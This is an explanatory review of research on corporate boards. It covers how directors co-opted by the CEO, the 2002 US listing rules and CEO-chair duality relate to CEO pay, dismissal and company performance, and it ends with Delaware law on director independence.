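Coles and colleagues measure inexperience by directors' average years of service. Taken alone, this average has no effect on the sensitivity of dismissal, on delta or on investment. Boards with longer-serving directors pay the CEO less, so inexperience may explain a little of the pay gap. But the results for Co-option hold when they remove the part of Co-option that average director tenure predicts.

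Average tenure is a crude measure of inexperience, though. A board with five directors in their first year and five in their nineteenth has the same average as a board whose directors are all in their tenth, but half of the first board is still learning the business. Counting the directors in their first two or three years would be a better test.

The co-option results also survive similar checks using Shivdasani and Yermack's committee-based measure of the CEO's involvement in nominations. By itself, involvement is associated with higher investment but not with higher pay, lower delta or more tolerance of poor returns. That is slightly awkward, because a CEO who sits on the committee that picks directors has the most obvious influence over them. However, the measure could explain little after 2002 because of the listing rules.

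### Are co-opted directors just insiders?

If co-option were only a proxy for having insiders on the board, the results should come from co-opted directors who work for the company or have ties to it, and co-opted directors who pass the independence test should monitor as well as other independent directors. To test this, Coles and colleagues split the co-opted directors into these two groups. They also looked at the independent directors who joined before the CEO took office. The table gives their estimates, with t-statistics in brackets. Each column comes from separate regressions, and each figure is the estimated change as that group's share of the board goes from 0 to 1.

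| | All co-opted directors | Co-opted and independent | Co-opted, not independent | Independent, joined before the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on group's share × return (dismissal) | 2.021 (3.4) | 3.138 (3.7) | 2.306 (2.7) | −2.899 (−3.4) |
| Log odds of dismissal when shares match the market | 3.817 (6.9) | 4.137 (6.1) | 2.245 (2.0) | −4.314 (−6.2) |
| Log of CEO pay | 0.223 (3.9) | 0.262 (3.9) | 0.130 (1.1) | −0.210 (−3.2) |
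| Delta, $ thousands | −296 (−1.6) | −500 (−2.3) | 351 (1.1) | 359 (1.9) |
| Capital spending ÷ assets | 0.005 (2.5) | 0.005 (2.1) | 0.010 (2.0) | −0.006 (−2.4) |

A positive figure in the first row means that poor returns do less to raise the chance of dismissal. A larger share of co-opted independent directors is associated with weaker oversight on every measure, including a significantly lower delta, so insiders do not explain the results. A larger share of independent directors who predate the CEO is associated with stronger oversight. When that share is one standard deviation (0.26) higher, pay is about 5% lower, and trailing the market by 30 percentage points multiplies the odds of dismissal by a factor about a quarter larger.

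These two findings are close to being one, because the regressions for co-opted independent directors appear to hold the overall share of independent directors fixed. One more co-opted independent director then means one fewer who was there before the CEO. The estimates in the second and fourth columns are therefore similar in size and opposite in sign, at 0.262 and −0.210 for pay and 3.138 and −2.899 for dismissal. We can't tell from them whether the early directors are unusually tough or the later ones unusually soft.

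Coles and colleagues conclude that independence makes no difference to monitoring once a director is co-opted. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the insider explanation. It rests mainly on independent and non-independent co-opted directors having similar estimated effects on dismissal, and both estimates are imprecise.

### Has the CEO earned a friendly board?

In the Hermalin–Weisbach bargaining model, a successful CEO wins friendlier directors as well as higher pay. That CEO's board should also react less to one bad year and approve more projects, so the CEO's ability could explain all of the results.

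The evidence that boards behave this way is fairly good. Graham and colleagues found that board independence falls faster after strong results. In the earlier version of the study, they also reported that independence falls less with tenure when the CEO's ability is more uncertain, and after events that weaken the CEO, such as an activist investor's campaign. To separate the effect of the CEO's ability from the effect of the appointments, a study needs boards that became more co-opted for a reason unrelated to the CEO's performance.

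The 2002 listing rules raised Co-option at some companies through no action of the CEO, because companies short of independent directors had to appoint more of them. Suppose a company had nine directors in 2001, of whom four were independent and three had joined under the CEO. Adding two independent directors gives it an independent majority of six out of eleven. It also raises Co-option from 0.33 (three of nine) to 0.45 (five of eleven), since both new directors joined under the sitting CEO.

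The usual method for such an event, called difference-in-differences, would compare the change in pay at these companies with the change at companies that already complied. It would credit co-option with everything the reforms did to the affected companies. But the same wave of reform also brought in independent committees, board meetings without management, and personal certification of the accounts by the CEO and finance chief. Coles and colleagues therefore compare how steeply pay rises with Co-option in each group, before and after the rules:

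ln(Pay) = β₀ + β₁ × Co-option + β₂ × After × Co-option + β₃ × Short × Co-option + β₄ × After × Short × Co-option + β₅ × After + β₆ × Short

After is 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before. Short is 1 for companies that lacked a majority of independent directors in 2001 and 0 for the rest. The regression also includes the usual controls, whose effects may differ between the groups and periods.

The slope of pay on Co-option may include both the true effect of co-option, which Coles and colleagues call the "clean" effect, and bias from whatever makes some companies have both co-opted boards and high pay, such as an able CEO. After 2002, it may also include the reforms' other effects.

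| | Before the rules (1996–2001) | After the rules (2002–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that already complied | β₁ = clean + bias | β₁ + β₂ = clean + bias + other effects |
| Companies that fell short | β₁ + β₃ = clean + their own bias | β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + β₄ = clean + other effects |

The bottom right cell has no bias, because the rules, not the CEO's success, are supposed to have caused the rise in co-option there. For companies that already complied, the only difference between the two periods is the reforms' other effects, so these equal β₂. Subtracting β₂ from the bottom right cell leaves the clean effect:

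Clean = (β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + β₄) − β₂ = β₁ + β₃ + β₄

The coefficient that an ordinary difference-in-differences study would report, β₄, turns out to be the bias at the affected companies with its sign reversed.

In an invented example, the clean effect is 0.10 and the reforms' other effects are −0.05. The bias is 0.15 at companies that complied and 0.20 at those that fell short. The slopes are then 0.25 and 0.20 in the top row, and 0.30 and 0.05 in the bottom row. Subtracting the change in the top row, −0.05, from the second slope in the bottom row, 0.05, gives the clean effect of 0.10.

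The method assumes that the reforms' other effects on the slope were the same in both groups and that the rules removed all the bias at the affected companies. If half the bias remained in the invented example, the method would give 0.20 instead of 0.10. It would also give 0.20 if the other effects were +0.05 at the affected companies and −0.05 elsewhere.

Some bias probably remains. The period after the rules lasts until 2010, and by then many affected companies had changed their CEO or replaced retiring directors in the ordinary way. Able CEOs presumably also kept bargaining for directors they liked, so the rules can have caused only some of the co-option on these boards.

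### What the experiment found

Coles and colleagues report the following estimates, again with t-statistics in brackets. The ordinary estimates differ slightly from those in their main tables.

| | Ordinary estimate | Clean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Co-option × return (dismissal) | 2.00 (3.4) | 8.92 (1.7) |
| Log of CEO pay | 0.23 (4.0) | 0.84 (3.3) |
| Delta, $ thousands | −285 (−1.6) | 836 (1.2) |
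| Capital spending ÷ assets | 0.006 (2.5) | 0.010 (1.0) |

The estimate for pay is significant at the 1% level and the one for dismissal at the 10% level, while those for delta and investment are not significant. Coles and colleagues take the results as broadly confirming their earlier ones. The signs for dismissal, pay and investment do match, but the sizes of the estimates are a problem.

A coefficient of 0.84 means that a fully co-opted board pays its CEO about 130% more than a board with no co-opted directors, while the ordinary estimate implies 26% more. On a ten-member board, each additional co-opted director raises average CEO pay by about $430,000 a year, compared with $110,000 under the ordinary estimate.

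The experiment implies that the ordinary estimate is too low by 0.61, although removing bias was expected to reduce the estimate. The concern was that able CEOs get both high pay and friendly boards, which would make the ordinary estimate too high. For it to be too low by 0.61, companies with fully co-opted boards would have to pay their CEOs 46% less than companies with no co-opted directors, apart from any effect of the appointments. Some CEOs may accept lower pay in return for a friendlier board, but probably not that much lower.

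Co-option may have had an unusually large effect at the affected companies, where insiders had been strong and the CEO perhaps dominated the board. More likely, 0.84 includes the effect of something else that happened to these companies. There is also a small doubt about the regression, because the printed equation has no separate term for affected companies after 2002, although the description of the controls suggests that the regression included one. Without that term, any general rise in pay at these companies would have inflated β₄.

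The dismissal estimate is too imprecise to use. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 19. If the coefficient on returns stayed near −2.15, as in the ordinary regression, the point estimate of 8.92 would mean that boards with more than a quarter of their directors co-opted were less likely to dismiss the CEO after a bad year than after a good one. Few CEOs lose their jobs in any year, and the affected companies were a minority, so the experiment had few dismissals at affected companies from which to estimate the effect.

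The delta estimate also weakens the case that the extra pay is not a reward for risk. In the experiment, delta rises with Co-option by more than its average value, and the confidence interval extends to about $2.2 million.

### The same rules, with a different result

Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, used the same rules to test whether the affected companies reacted more strongly to poor results afterwards. They studied 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009, of which 306 had lacked a majority of independent directors in 2001. The other reforms did not affect the two groups equally, since 61% of the 306 companies also lacked a fully independent compensation committee, compared with 18% of the rest.

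Guo and Masulis cite a study by Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2010), which found that a more independent board had no effect on the CEO's total pay, but that companies forced to adopt an independent compensation committee raised it. Some of the 0.84 pay estimate could therefore come from the committee requirement.

Guo and Masulis used news reports and the CEO's age to identify forced departures, and left out dismissals for misconduct. Hewlett-Packard's CEO Mark Hurd, for example, lost his job in 2010 for breaching company standards, although the shares had beaten the market by 101% over his five years. Guo and Masulis matched companies affected by the rules with similar ones in the same industry that had already complied, and treated 2005, when the last deadline passed, as the first year under the rules.

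Among affected companies in the worst third for share returns, the dismissal rate rose from 3.5% to 8.5% a year, while at the matched companies it fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. A regression with controls and an intercept for each company estimates the effect of having returns at the 25th percentile rather than the 75th. Before the rules, the weaker returns raised the risk of dismissal by 1.5 percentage points at affected companies. Afterwards, this effect grew by 2.4 points relative to the matched companies. The increase came almost entirely from the worst fifth of performers, whose shares had typically trailed the market by about 40 points.

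The rule requiring a fully independent nominating committee had a separate effect of similar size on dismissals. The effect appeared even at companies that already had an independent majority, and it was stronger where the CEO had sat on the committee. The rules on audit and compensation committees made no difference to dismissals. This makes a general change in the climate after the scandals a less likely explanation, because such a change should have produced an effect for those rules too.

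The evidence for an effect is weaker for the independent majority than for the nominating committee. Of the companies without an independent majority, 95% also lacked an independent nominating committee, so the two effects are hard to separate. When Guo and Masulis include both in one regression, the nominating committee's effect remains clearly significant, but the majority's effect shrinks and has a t-statistic of only −1.4. The majority's effect is stronger in other versions of the test.

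Two other studies disagree with Guo and Masulis, though neither directly contradicts them. Dah and Hurst (2016), in *Board composition, CEO turnover and firm value*, report that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act boards dominated by independent directors were less likely to remove a CEO for poor performance. Kay and Vojtech, in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, used data on a wider range of company sizes and found that the rules failed to reduce excess pay or raise low turnover. Their turnover result concerns how often CEOs leave, not how strongly boards react to company performance, and dismissals became rarer in the later period even at the companies that Guo and Masulis used for comparison. Guo and Masulis's study is more convincing because of its matching and its separate tests of each rule, but the effect of the rules is not settled.

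### Can both be right?

Raising Co-option from 0.33 to 0.45, as in the nine-member example, should make dismissal about a sixth less sensitive to returns on the ordinary estimates and nearly three-quarters less sensitive on the clean estimate. But Guo and Masulis find that sensitivity at the affected companies more than doubled.

This is fairly easy to reconcile with the ordinary estimates. Guo and Masulis measure the total effect of the rules on the affected companies, whereas Coles and colleagues compare boards with more and fewer co-opted directors. All the affected boards could have become tougher, with the least co-opted ones becoming toughest.

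It also matters whom the new directors replaced. Guo and Masulis find that 92% of the companies without an independent majority both added directors and dropped existing ones. In the nine-member example, suppose two insiders leave as the two independent directors arrive. Co-option rises to 0.56 if the insiders predate the CEO, but stays at 0.33 if the CEO had brought them in. In the second case the board has swapped two of the CEO's subordinates for two outsiders, so it would very likely become tougher.

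The new directors were probably also less beholden to the CEO than earlier appointees. Most of the affected companies had to reform their nominating committee at the same time, so many of these directors joined during the CEO's tenure but were chosen by a committee that did not include the CEO. Guo and Masulis's finding on nominating committees is good evidence that a CEO who helps choose directors gets weaker oversight, which is the idea behind co-option. It also suggests that joining dates are a less reliable indicator of the CEO's influence after 2002 than before.

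The claim that independence makes no difference once a director is co-opted is much harder to reconcile with these results. If co-opted independent directors monitored no better than co-opted insiders, a rule that brought in more of them would hardly have made boards so much quicker to act. The clean estimate of 8.92 is also hard to reconcile with the results, and could be right only if the other changes at the affected companies had outweighed the effect it implies.

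### The CEO's other appointments

The rules also led CEOs to make different executive appointments. In *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, Kim and Lu (2010) counted how many of each company's four best-paid executives below the CEO had been hired or promoted by that CEO. They adjusted the count for the CEO's tenure, because a long-serving CEO will have appointed more of the team regardless of the rules, and for the executives' years in office and whether the CEO came from outside the company.

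After the rules, this adjusted share rose by 22.9% of a standard deviation at companies that had lacked an independent majority, and did not change at other companies. The affected CEOs also chose more people they had worked with at a previous employer. Turnover in their top teams was no higher than elsewhere, so they didn't do this by replacing executives more often. Companies that had moved to an independent majority by choice before the rules saw no such increase.

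Kim and Lu suggest that CEOs who could no longer have allies on the board filled executive positions with them instead. The pattern appears only at companies under weak outside pressure, as measured by competition, the concentration of institutional shareholdings, or whether a large shareholder sat on the board. CEOs at such companies have more freedom to choose colleagues for loyalty.

Kim and Lu's results fit better with Guo and Masulis's than with the clean estimates, because a CEO who had filled the new seats with friends would have had less need for loyal executives. Kim and Lu recognise that a CEO might persuade the board to choose new directors who dislike monitoring. They did not pursue the idea because that dislike is hard to measure and a director may become more vigilant after joining.

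Their result also makes the natural experiment harder to interpret. The affected companies gained new directors and more executives who owed their positions to the CEO, while the companies that already complied did not. If some of the newly appointed executives were finance chiefs, part of the rise in pay may be the premium that Dikolli and colleagues found for CEOs with a co-opted finance chief.

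Among affected companies, those where the CEO had appointed more of the team also had lower market value relative to assets, and investors reacted less favourably to their acquisitions. The announcement return was 0.22 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of the team the CEO had appointed, against an average return of 0.5%. This is weaker evidence than the change in appointments, because a company in difficulty may both replace its managers and lose value.

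### Other accidents of timing

Researchers have looked for other influences on a board that don't involve the CEO. Guo and Masulis describe a study by Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis (2013), which used the number of suitable director candidates living near a company's headquarters. Companies with more candidates nearby have more independent boards for reasons unconnected with the CEO. The study found that independence makes CEO dismissal more sensitive to performance and improves company results, though it left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit from anywhere. It did not test whether it matters who was CEO when the directors joined.

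Directors' sudden deaths offer better evidence about cause, because nobody chooses their timing. Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, measured directors' power by how central they were in the network of business contacts. When a powerful independent director died suddenly, the company's shares fell significantly. The sudden deaths of other independent directors had no such effect. This supports the view that independent directors differ greatly in value, but the study compared directors by their connections, not by who was CEO when they joined the board.

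The same method could test co-option. When an independent director who predates the CEO dies, the replacement joins under the current CEO, and on a ten-member board Co-option rises by 0.1. When a co-opted director dies and the company fills the seat, Co-option stays the same. Both boards have replaced a director, so comparing them would separate the effect of co-option from the disruption and inexperience that follow any death. Khanna and colleagues used deaths in a similar way to study fraud, but they counted executives as well as directors.

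Retirements are more common than deaths but are less reliable evidence, because directors may leave when they see trouble coming. A fixed retirement age avoids most of that problem, since directors' birthdays determine when they leave.

The difficulty is that there are too few cases. The ordinary estimate is that one more co-opted seat raises pay by about 2%, which is small next to the normal variation in CEO pay. An effect on dismissals would be harder still to detect, because even 200 deaths followed for five years each would give only 1,000 company-years, or about 25 dismissals at the rate in Coles and colleagues' sample.

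## Does it matter whether the CEO also chairs the board?

The 2002 listing rules took chief executives off the nominating committee but let them keep chairing the board. A CEO who does both jobs leads the directors who are supposed to judge the CEO's work. Brickley, Coles and Jarrell (1997), in *Leadership structure*, quote an official of Britain's Institute of Directors who compared this to "marking his own exam papers". Researchers call the arrangement CEO duality, and they used it as a sign of a powerful CEO long before anyone measured co-option, partly because it is easy to observe.

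### What a chair controls

The chair runs the board's meetings, has the largest say in the agenda, and influences what directors read beforehand. The economist Michael Jensen, whom Brickley and colleagues quote, argued that the chair also oversees the CEO's hiring, evaluation, pay and dismissal, and that no CEO can do this without a personal interest in the result.

Suppose a company's shares have fallen by a third and four directors want to discuss replacing the CEO. If the chair is independent, they can ask for a special meeting and probably get one within days. If the CEO is the chair, they have to ask the CEO to schedule it or organise one without telling the CEO, not knowing how many colleagues would come.

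Directors get much of their information about the company from the CEO, which makes it harder for outsiders to control. In a model by Adams and Ferreira (2007), a CEO may withhold precise information because it would help the directors monitor more closely. The model also predicts that a CEO with more power over the board will share more. Combining the roles of CEO and chair could therefore improve the directors' advice even as it weakens their oversight.

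Companies that combine the posts usually appoint a lead independent director. This director leads the meetings outside directors hold without management, passes their views to the CEO, comments on agendas and meeting schedules, and may talk to large shareholders. The CEO still chairs the full board. At a 2008 conference, one non-executive chair rated an independent chair ten out of ten and a lead director about four.

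Chen and Ma (2017), in *Do Lead Directors Enhance Monitoring by the Board?*, tested whether a lead director is worth having. Almost no public company had one before 2003, but about 70% of the S&P 500 did by 2013. Using S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2015, Chen and Ma matched those that created the post with similar ones. They estimated that when a company's industry-adjusted share return fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the chance of the CEO being forced out was more than a third higher with a lead director.

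A board that is ready to dismiss its CEO may also be readier to appoint a lead director, so Chen and Ma studied two changes that came from outside the companies. In 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, changed its policy on board leadership. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to explain their leadership structure. Both changes were aimed mainly at companies whose CEO was also chair. Many of these companies then appointed a lead director, while other companies hardly reacted. After the 2004 change, the same fall in returns raised the risk of dismissal by 1.03 percentage points more at the targeted companies than at the others. After the 2010 change, the difference was 1.23 points.

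These effects are large because boards force out only a few percent of CEOs a year. The 2004 result is less reliable because companies were adapting to the new listing rules at the same time. The 2010 result doesn't have that problem.

Chen and Ma also classified 27,789 duties that companies assigned to lead directors. Control over meetings and agendas, and over information flow, made CEO dismissal more sensitive to performance after both changes. Contact with large shareholders mattered only after the first change, and the right to hire outside experts only after the second. Overseeing management or the other directors had no detectable effect. A lead director therefore seems to help most by taking over some of the chair's duties.

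### How many CEOs chair their boards

It used to be normal for the CEO of a large US company to also chair the board, but now only a minority do. The table combines figures from Brickley and colleagues; *Separation of Chair and CEO Roles* (2011), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance; and Marchis-Mouren's *CEO/Chair Leadership*, a report for The Conference Board. Their definitions of an independent chair differ somewhat.

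| Year | Companies | CEO is chair | Independent chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 661 large US companies | 81% | 3% |
| 2009 | S&P 500 | about 63% | 16% |
| 2020 | S&P 500 | 47% | 33% |
| 2025 | S&P 500 | 42% | 39% |

The two percentages for each year don't add up to 100, because a chair can be neither the CEO nor independent. In 1988, 93 of the 661 companies had a separate chair, but 61 of those chairs were former CEOs or presidents of the company, and only 17 had never worked for it or an affiliate. In 2025, just under 20% of S&P 500 companies had a chair who was neither the CEO nor independent, often the founder or the previous CEO.

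Smaller companies combine the posts less often. In the Russell 3000, a much broader index than the S&P 500, 34% of CEOs also chaired the board in 2025, and 46% of companies had an independent chair. Counts also vary by source. In *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate*, Tellez reports that 46% of S&P 500 companies combined the posts at the end of 2025, four percentage points above Marchis-Mouren's figure.

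CEOs rarely become chair on their first day; only 3 of the 65 new S&P 500 CEOs in 2025 did. In about half of recent US successions, the old CEO stayed on as executive chair, usually for about two years, according to research that Marchis-Mouren cites. A new CEO may therefore start with no co-opted directors and with their predecessor as chair.

### Does duality protect a CEO from dismissal?

Goyal and Park (2002), in *Board leadership structure and CEO turnover*, found that CEO turnover is significantly less sensitive to company performance when the CEO also chairs the board. They concluded that boards without an independent leader find it difficult to remove a poorly performing CEO.

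Coles and colleagues controlled for duality in their regressions of forced departures and got different results. The coefficient on duality is −1.148 (z = −5.3), so when the shares match the market, a CEO who is also chair has about a third the odds of dismissal of one who isn't (e^−1.148 = 0.32). A 2.5% risk would fall to about 0.8%. But duality has no detectable effect on how strongly boards react to poor returns. The coefficient on the product of duality and returns is 0.100 (z = 0.3), far below the one for Co-option in the same regression. The 95% confidence interval for this coefficient is roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate effect is still possible.

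The lower dismissal rate of CEOs who chair their boards is probably exaggerated. Coles and colleagues count a departure as forced only if the CEO is under 60, and CEOs who chair their boards are older. In Brickley and colleagues' 1988 data, their median age was 58.5, against 53.2 for other CEOs. Suppose boards dismiss 4% of both groups each year at every age, but 45% of the CEOs who chair their boards are 60 or older, compared with 15% of the others. The measured dismissal rates would then be 2.2% and 3.4%, a difference caused only by the age rule.

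That would not explain odds as low as a third, but the timing of the appointment may explain much of the rest. Boards often wait a few years before making a CEO chair, and they dismiss some of the failures during that time, so the CEOs who become chair are those who have not been dismissed.

Several differences could explain why Coles and colleagues don't find the lower sensitivity that Goyal and Park do. The studies cover different years and may classify departures differently. Coles and colleagues also allow the effect of returns to vary with co-option. A CEO who is chair has usually served longer and so has more co-opted directors. If those directors make the board lenient, a study that looks only at duality will attribute their effect to duality. That would fit both results, although the co-option estimate has problems of its own.

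A lower rate of dismissal is not always bad for the company. *The double-edged sword of CEO/chairperson duality in corporatized state-owned firms* (Firth, Wong and Yang, 2014) found that duality in Chinese companies was also associated with less turnover of top managers when profits were high. Replacing the top manager of such a company would probably have reduced its value.

### Do companies do better with a separate chair?

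Jensen and many investors expected companies to do better if someone other than the CEO chaired the board. Brickley and colleagues doubted this, because an independent chair needs supervision too and may have little money at stake. The CEO knows the business better, and passing that knowledge to a separate chair takes time and is never complete. Splitting the posts can also make it unclear who is in charge and who is to blame when things go wrong.

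Their main argument concerned succession. Many US companies used a process called "passing the baton", in which the old CEO stays on as chair while the new one settles in. If the new CEO proves capable, the board makes them chair as well. A company with separate posts may therefore not be opposed to combining them, but only be in transition between two CEOs who hold both. A rule requiring separate posts would also take away a reward that boards use to motivate new CEOs.

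To test this, Brickley and colleagues followed 50 CEOs who had served less than three years and were not yet chair. Within five years, 24 had become chair and seven had left both the job and the board. The median annual share return was 5.4% before promotion for those who became chair and −28.4% before departure for those who left. Of the remaining 19, only five were still CEO without being chair, and in each case the chair was a founder or long-serving executive with a large shareholding.

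They then compared the 535 companies whose CEO was chair with the 93 that had a separate chair. (They call separate posts "dual leadership", almost the opposite of CEO duality.) The median return on capital in 1988 was 15.2% with duality and 13.8% without. Over the next three years the two groups earned nearly the same return on capital, but the median share return was 13.5% a year with duality and 9.1% without. In regressions controlling for size, CEO tenure and whether the company was in finance, duality was associated with better performance on seven of eight measures, and three of those differences were statistically significant.

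Investors hardly reacted when companies split or combined the posts of CEO and chair. Over the two days around 102 announcements of a split, the companies' shares did not move significantly against the market. In the 61 cases with no other company news, they fell by 0.7% on average, which is significant on one statistical test but not on two others. The 162 announcements of a combination had no significant effect overall either. But most of these changes were steps in a planned succession, which investors could see coming, so their mild reaction is weak evidence of what a permanent independent chair is worth.

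Brickley and colleagues also noted that no large company in their 1988 data had an outside chair without special ties to it. They thought it unlikely that so many companies had chosen badly and survived. That argument is weaker now that 39% of S&P 500 companies have an independent chair. Either circumstances have changed or many boards in 1988 were following custom.

### Shocks and forced splits

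The effect of duality is hard to separate from a company's reasons for choosing it. Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO duality and firm performance*, studied the 1989 free-trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which individual companies did not choose but which changed the competition they faced. When this happened, companies with duality outperformed the others by 3–4%, and by more where it is harder for outsiders to learn about the business. That fits the claim that one leader can respond faster. The agreement surprised the companies, but their leadership structures were not random, so those with duality might have coped better for other reasons. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary years.

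Dey, Engel and Liu (2011), in *CEO and board chair roles*, studied companies that split the two posts under pressure from investors. Their shares reacted worse to the announcement, their later performance was weaker, and their investments added less to shareholders' wealth. These results were most pronounced at companies whose characteristics would normally lead them to combine the posts. According to a 2012 summary, reposted on the blog page *To split CEO or not to* (2023), the pressured companies' return on assets was 1.8% lower than that of companies that split voluntarily and 3.4% lower than that of a control group.

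Investors usually press for change at companies they expect to do badly, though, so a company may do badly after a split without the split having caused it. The larger effect at companies suited to duality is better evidence of harm, because general pessimism about the targets would not obviously produce it. Splits may also do damage when they humiliate the CEO. *CEO-Board Chair Separation* (2013), another post on the Harvard Law School Forum, distinguishes three ways of separating the roles and advises boards to have a better reason than "best practice", particularly if they are demoting a sitting CEO.

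### Britain after the Cadbury Report

Britain's official advice has been against duality, where one person is both chair and CEO, since the Cadbury Report strongly recommended separating the roles in 1992. *The dynamics of CEO-COB roles* (Mejía-Amaya, Pombo and López-Iturriaga, 2025) traces similar advice in most other countries back to that report. The codes that give this advice usually work by "comply or explain", so a company can keep duality if it gives a reason.

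Most British companies, unlike most American ones, already separated the two posts before the report. Dalton and Kesner (1987), cited by Brickley and colleagues, found that one person held both posts at 30% of the British companies examined, 82% of the American and 11% of the Japanese. Comparing British and American performance after 1992 would therefore reveal little about the advice. The companies worth studying are the minority that still combined the posts in 1992 and then separated them.

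Separating the CEO and chair roles did not guarantee an independent chair in Britain either. *Separation of Chair and CEO Roles* reports that around 25% of British companies had a truly independent chair, compared with 16% of S&P 500 companies.

### Why the studies disagree

*CEO Duality and Firm Performance* (Yu, 2023) reviews 314 studies of leadership structure and company performance. The findings are mixed, which Yu attributes to differences in how researchers measure performance, choose companies, design tests and account for boards choosing their own structure.

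Yang and Zhao found that combining the two roles, known as duality, helped more where information about the company is costly to obtain. But Mejía-Amaya and colleagues report that Hsu and others (2021) found that Taiwanese companies with high information costs did worse under duality. They also write that studies allowing for feedback between governance and performance mostly find lower company value with duality. In one of these, Duru and others (2016), the loss was smaller at US companies with more independent boards. Tellez finds no significant difference in ten-year return on capital between companies with and without duality, across thousands of company-years.

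An invented example shows how boards' choices can produce such results. Suppose a company earns 12% on its capital with an able CEO and 8% with an ordinary one. Boards make able CEOs chair once they have proved themselves, and ordinary CEOs never become chair. Out of 100 companies, 40 have an able CEO who is also chair, 20 have an able CEO who has not yet proved themselves, and 40 have an ordinary CEO. Combining the two roles itself lowers returns by one percentage point, perhaps because the board becomes less watchful.

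The companies with duality then earn 11%, and the others earn 9.3% on average. A researcher who compares the two groups will find higher returns at the companies with duality, even though each of them would earn more without it.

Comparing the same companies before and after the CEO becomes chair can make combining the roles look more harmful than it is, because returns tend to fall back to normal after the good run that led the board to appoint the CEO as chair.

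Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin (2016), in *Competition for Managers and Corporate Governance*, found that companies whose CEO also chairs the board tend to perform better than others around a change of CEO and worse at other times. They argue that companies competing for talented managers have to offer both posts and accept weaker governance. If the two effects cancel out, a study that averages over all years will find no correlation.

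In *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO-chair duality*, Jayaraman and colleagues (2021) follow Hermalin and Weisbach in treating a board's structure, including duality, as the outcome of bargaining. They also cite a review by Krause and others (2014), who concluded from the mixed evidence that boards should be free to choose whether to combine the two posts and that a rule requiring separation would be unwise.

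### The reasons companies give

The SEC's disclosure rule made companies state why they combined or separated the posts of CEO and chair. Goergen, Limbach and Scholz-Daneshgari, in *Firms’ Rationales for CEO Duality*, read the first explanations from S&P 500 companies. Of the companies whose CEO also chaired the board, 56% said that this gave the company unified leadership, 46% mentioned the CEO's knowledge of the business, and 23% described the CEO as a bridge between management and the board. Of those with separate posts, 33% said that the two jobs were different and 30% that a separate chair made oversight easier.

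A company is unlikely to write that its CEO insisted on being chair, so these explanations can't show why boards choose duality. But they were not all boilerplate, as their wording overlapped by only 13% on average. When companies cited unified leadership as the reason, share prices rose at small, simple companies and at those in competitive, fast-changing industries, but fell at large, complex ones.

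Yet duality is most common at the largest companies. Marchis-Mouren finds that close to half of companies with revenue above $25 billion had it in 2025. If investors judged correctly, many of the companies that combine the posts should not. Large companies may need to recruit and keep stronger CEOs, which could explain why their CEOs get the chair but doesn't show that shareholders gain.

### What investors ask for

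Shareholders who want an independent chair can put a proposal to the annual meeting. Support for these proposals averages in the low 30 percent range, and Marchis-Mouren counts only three that passed between 2020 and 2025, two in 2020 and one in 2021. Two individual investors, John Chevedden and Kenneth Steiner, filed 206 of the proposals.

The policies of two of the largest fund managers help to explain why so few proposals for an independent chair pass. Vanguard generally votes against them and accepts either an independent chair or a lead independent director with real authority. BlackRock leaves the choice to the board unless it has serious and lasting concerns about governance. ISS generally recommends voting for an independent chair, and another adviser, Glass Lewis, generally supports proposals it considers well drafted. The fund managers' position is reasonable on the evidence, since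 no study shows that a separate chair is better for every company, and Chen and Ma found that lead directors with the right powers make a difference.

### Duality or co-option?

Duality and co-option both tend to come with a long tenure. A CEO normally becomes chair in one step, by a decision of the board, whereas co-option builds up gradually. Duality is therefore more obviously a reward, and comparisons based on it are more distorted by differences in CEOs' ability. Co-option depends partly on when directors happen to retire, which makes it the better starting point for research on cause and effect.

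In Coles and colleagues' regression, when a company's shares perform in line with the market, CEOs who also chair the board are less likely to lose their jobs, while those with more co-opted boards are more likely to. An index of CEO power that adds the two factors together, as Morse and colleagues' broader measure partly does, can hide such differences. There is some evidence that each factor matters separately for pay. Core and colleagues found higher pay both where the CEO was chair and where the CEO had appointed the outside directors. But Brickley and colleagues found no significant link between chairing the board and pay after controlling for company size, the CEO's tenure and share performance.

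An independent chair can also be a co-opted director. On a ten-member board where five directors joined under the CEO, the directors could replace the CEO as chair with one of those five. Duality would end, but Co-option would stay at 0.5, and the company would meet Vanguard's standard if the new chair passed the usual test of independence. A co-opted director would then control the agenda and the meetings.

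## Which rules take the choice of directors away from the CEO?

The 2002 listing rules took CEOs off the nominating committee, and Guo and Masulis found that affected companies became quicker to dismiss a CEO after poor results. Few US rules go further. The sitting board still draws up the list of candidates, and courts rarely hold it against directors that they joined under the CEO, or even that the CEO suggested them.

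### Why nomination rarely counts against a director

Delaware is the legal home of most large US companies, so its courts settle many disputes over director independence. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the state's Supreme Court held that being put forward by whoever controlled the election is not enough to show that a director lacks independence. The court called this "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director".

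A practical reason for the rule is that if joining under the CEO disqualified a director, about half the directors on the average board in Coles and colleagues' sample would fail the test.

In March 2025 Delaware added a similar rule to section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions where a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal stake, such as a CEO's pay award. Under the amended section, the "designation, nomination, or vote in the election of the director" by someone with a material interest in a transaction "shall not, of itself, be evidence that a director is not a disinterested director". A disinterested director is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does.

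The words "of itself" allow a shareholder to cite the nomination alongside other evidence, but the same amendment made that other evidence harder to use. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, a court must presume that the director is disinterested unless the shareholder produces "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Since the board makes that decision, co-opted directors can help certify one another as independent.

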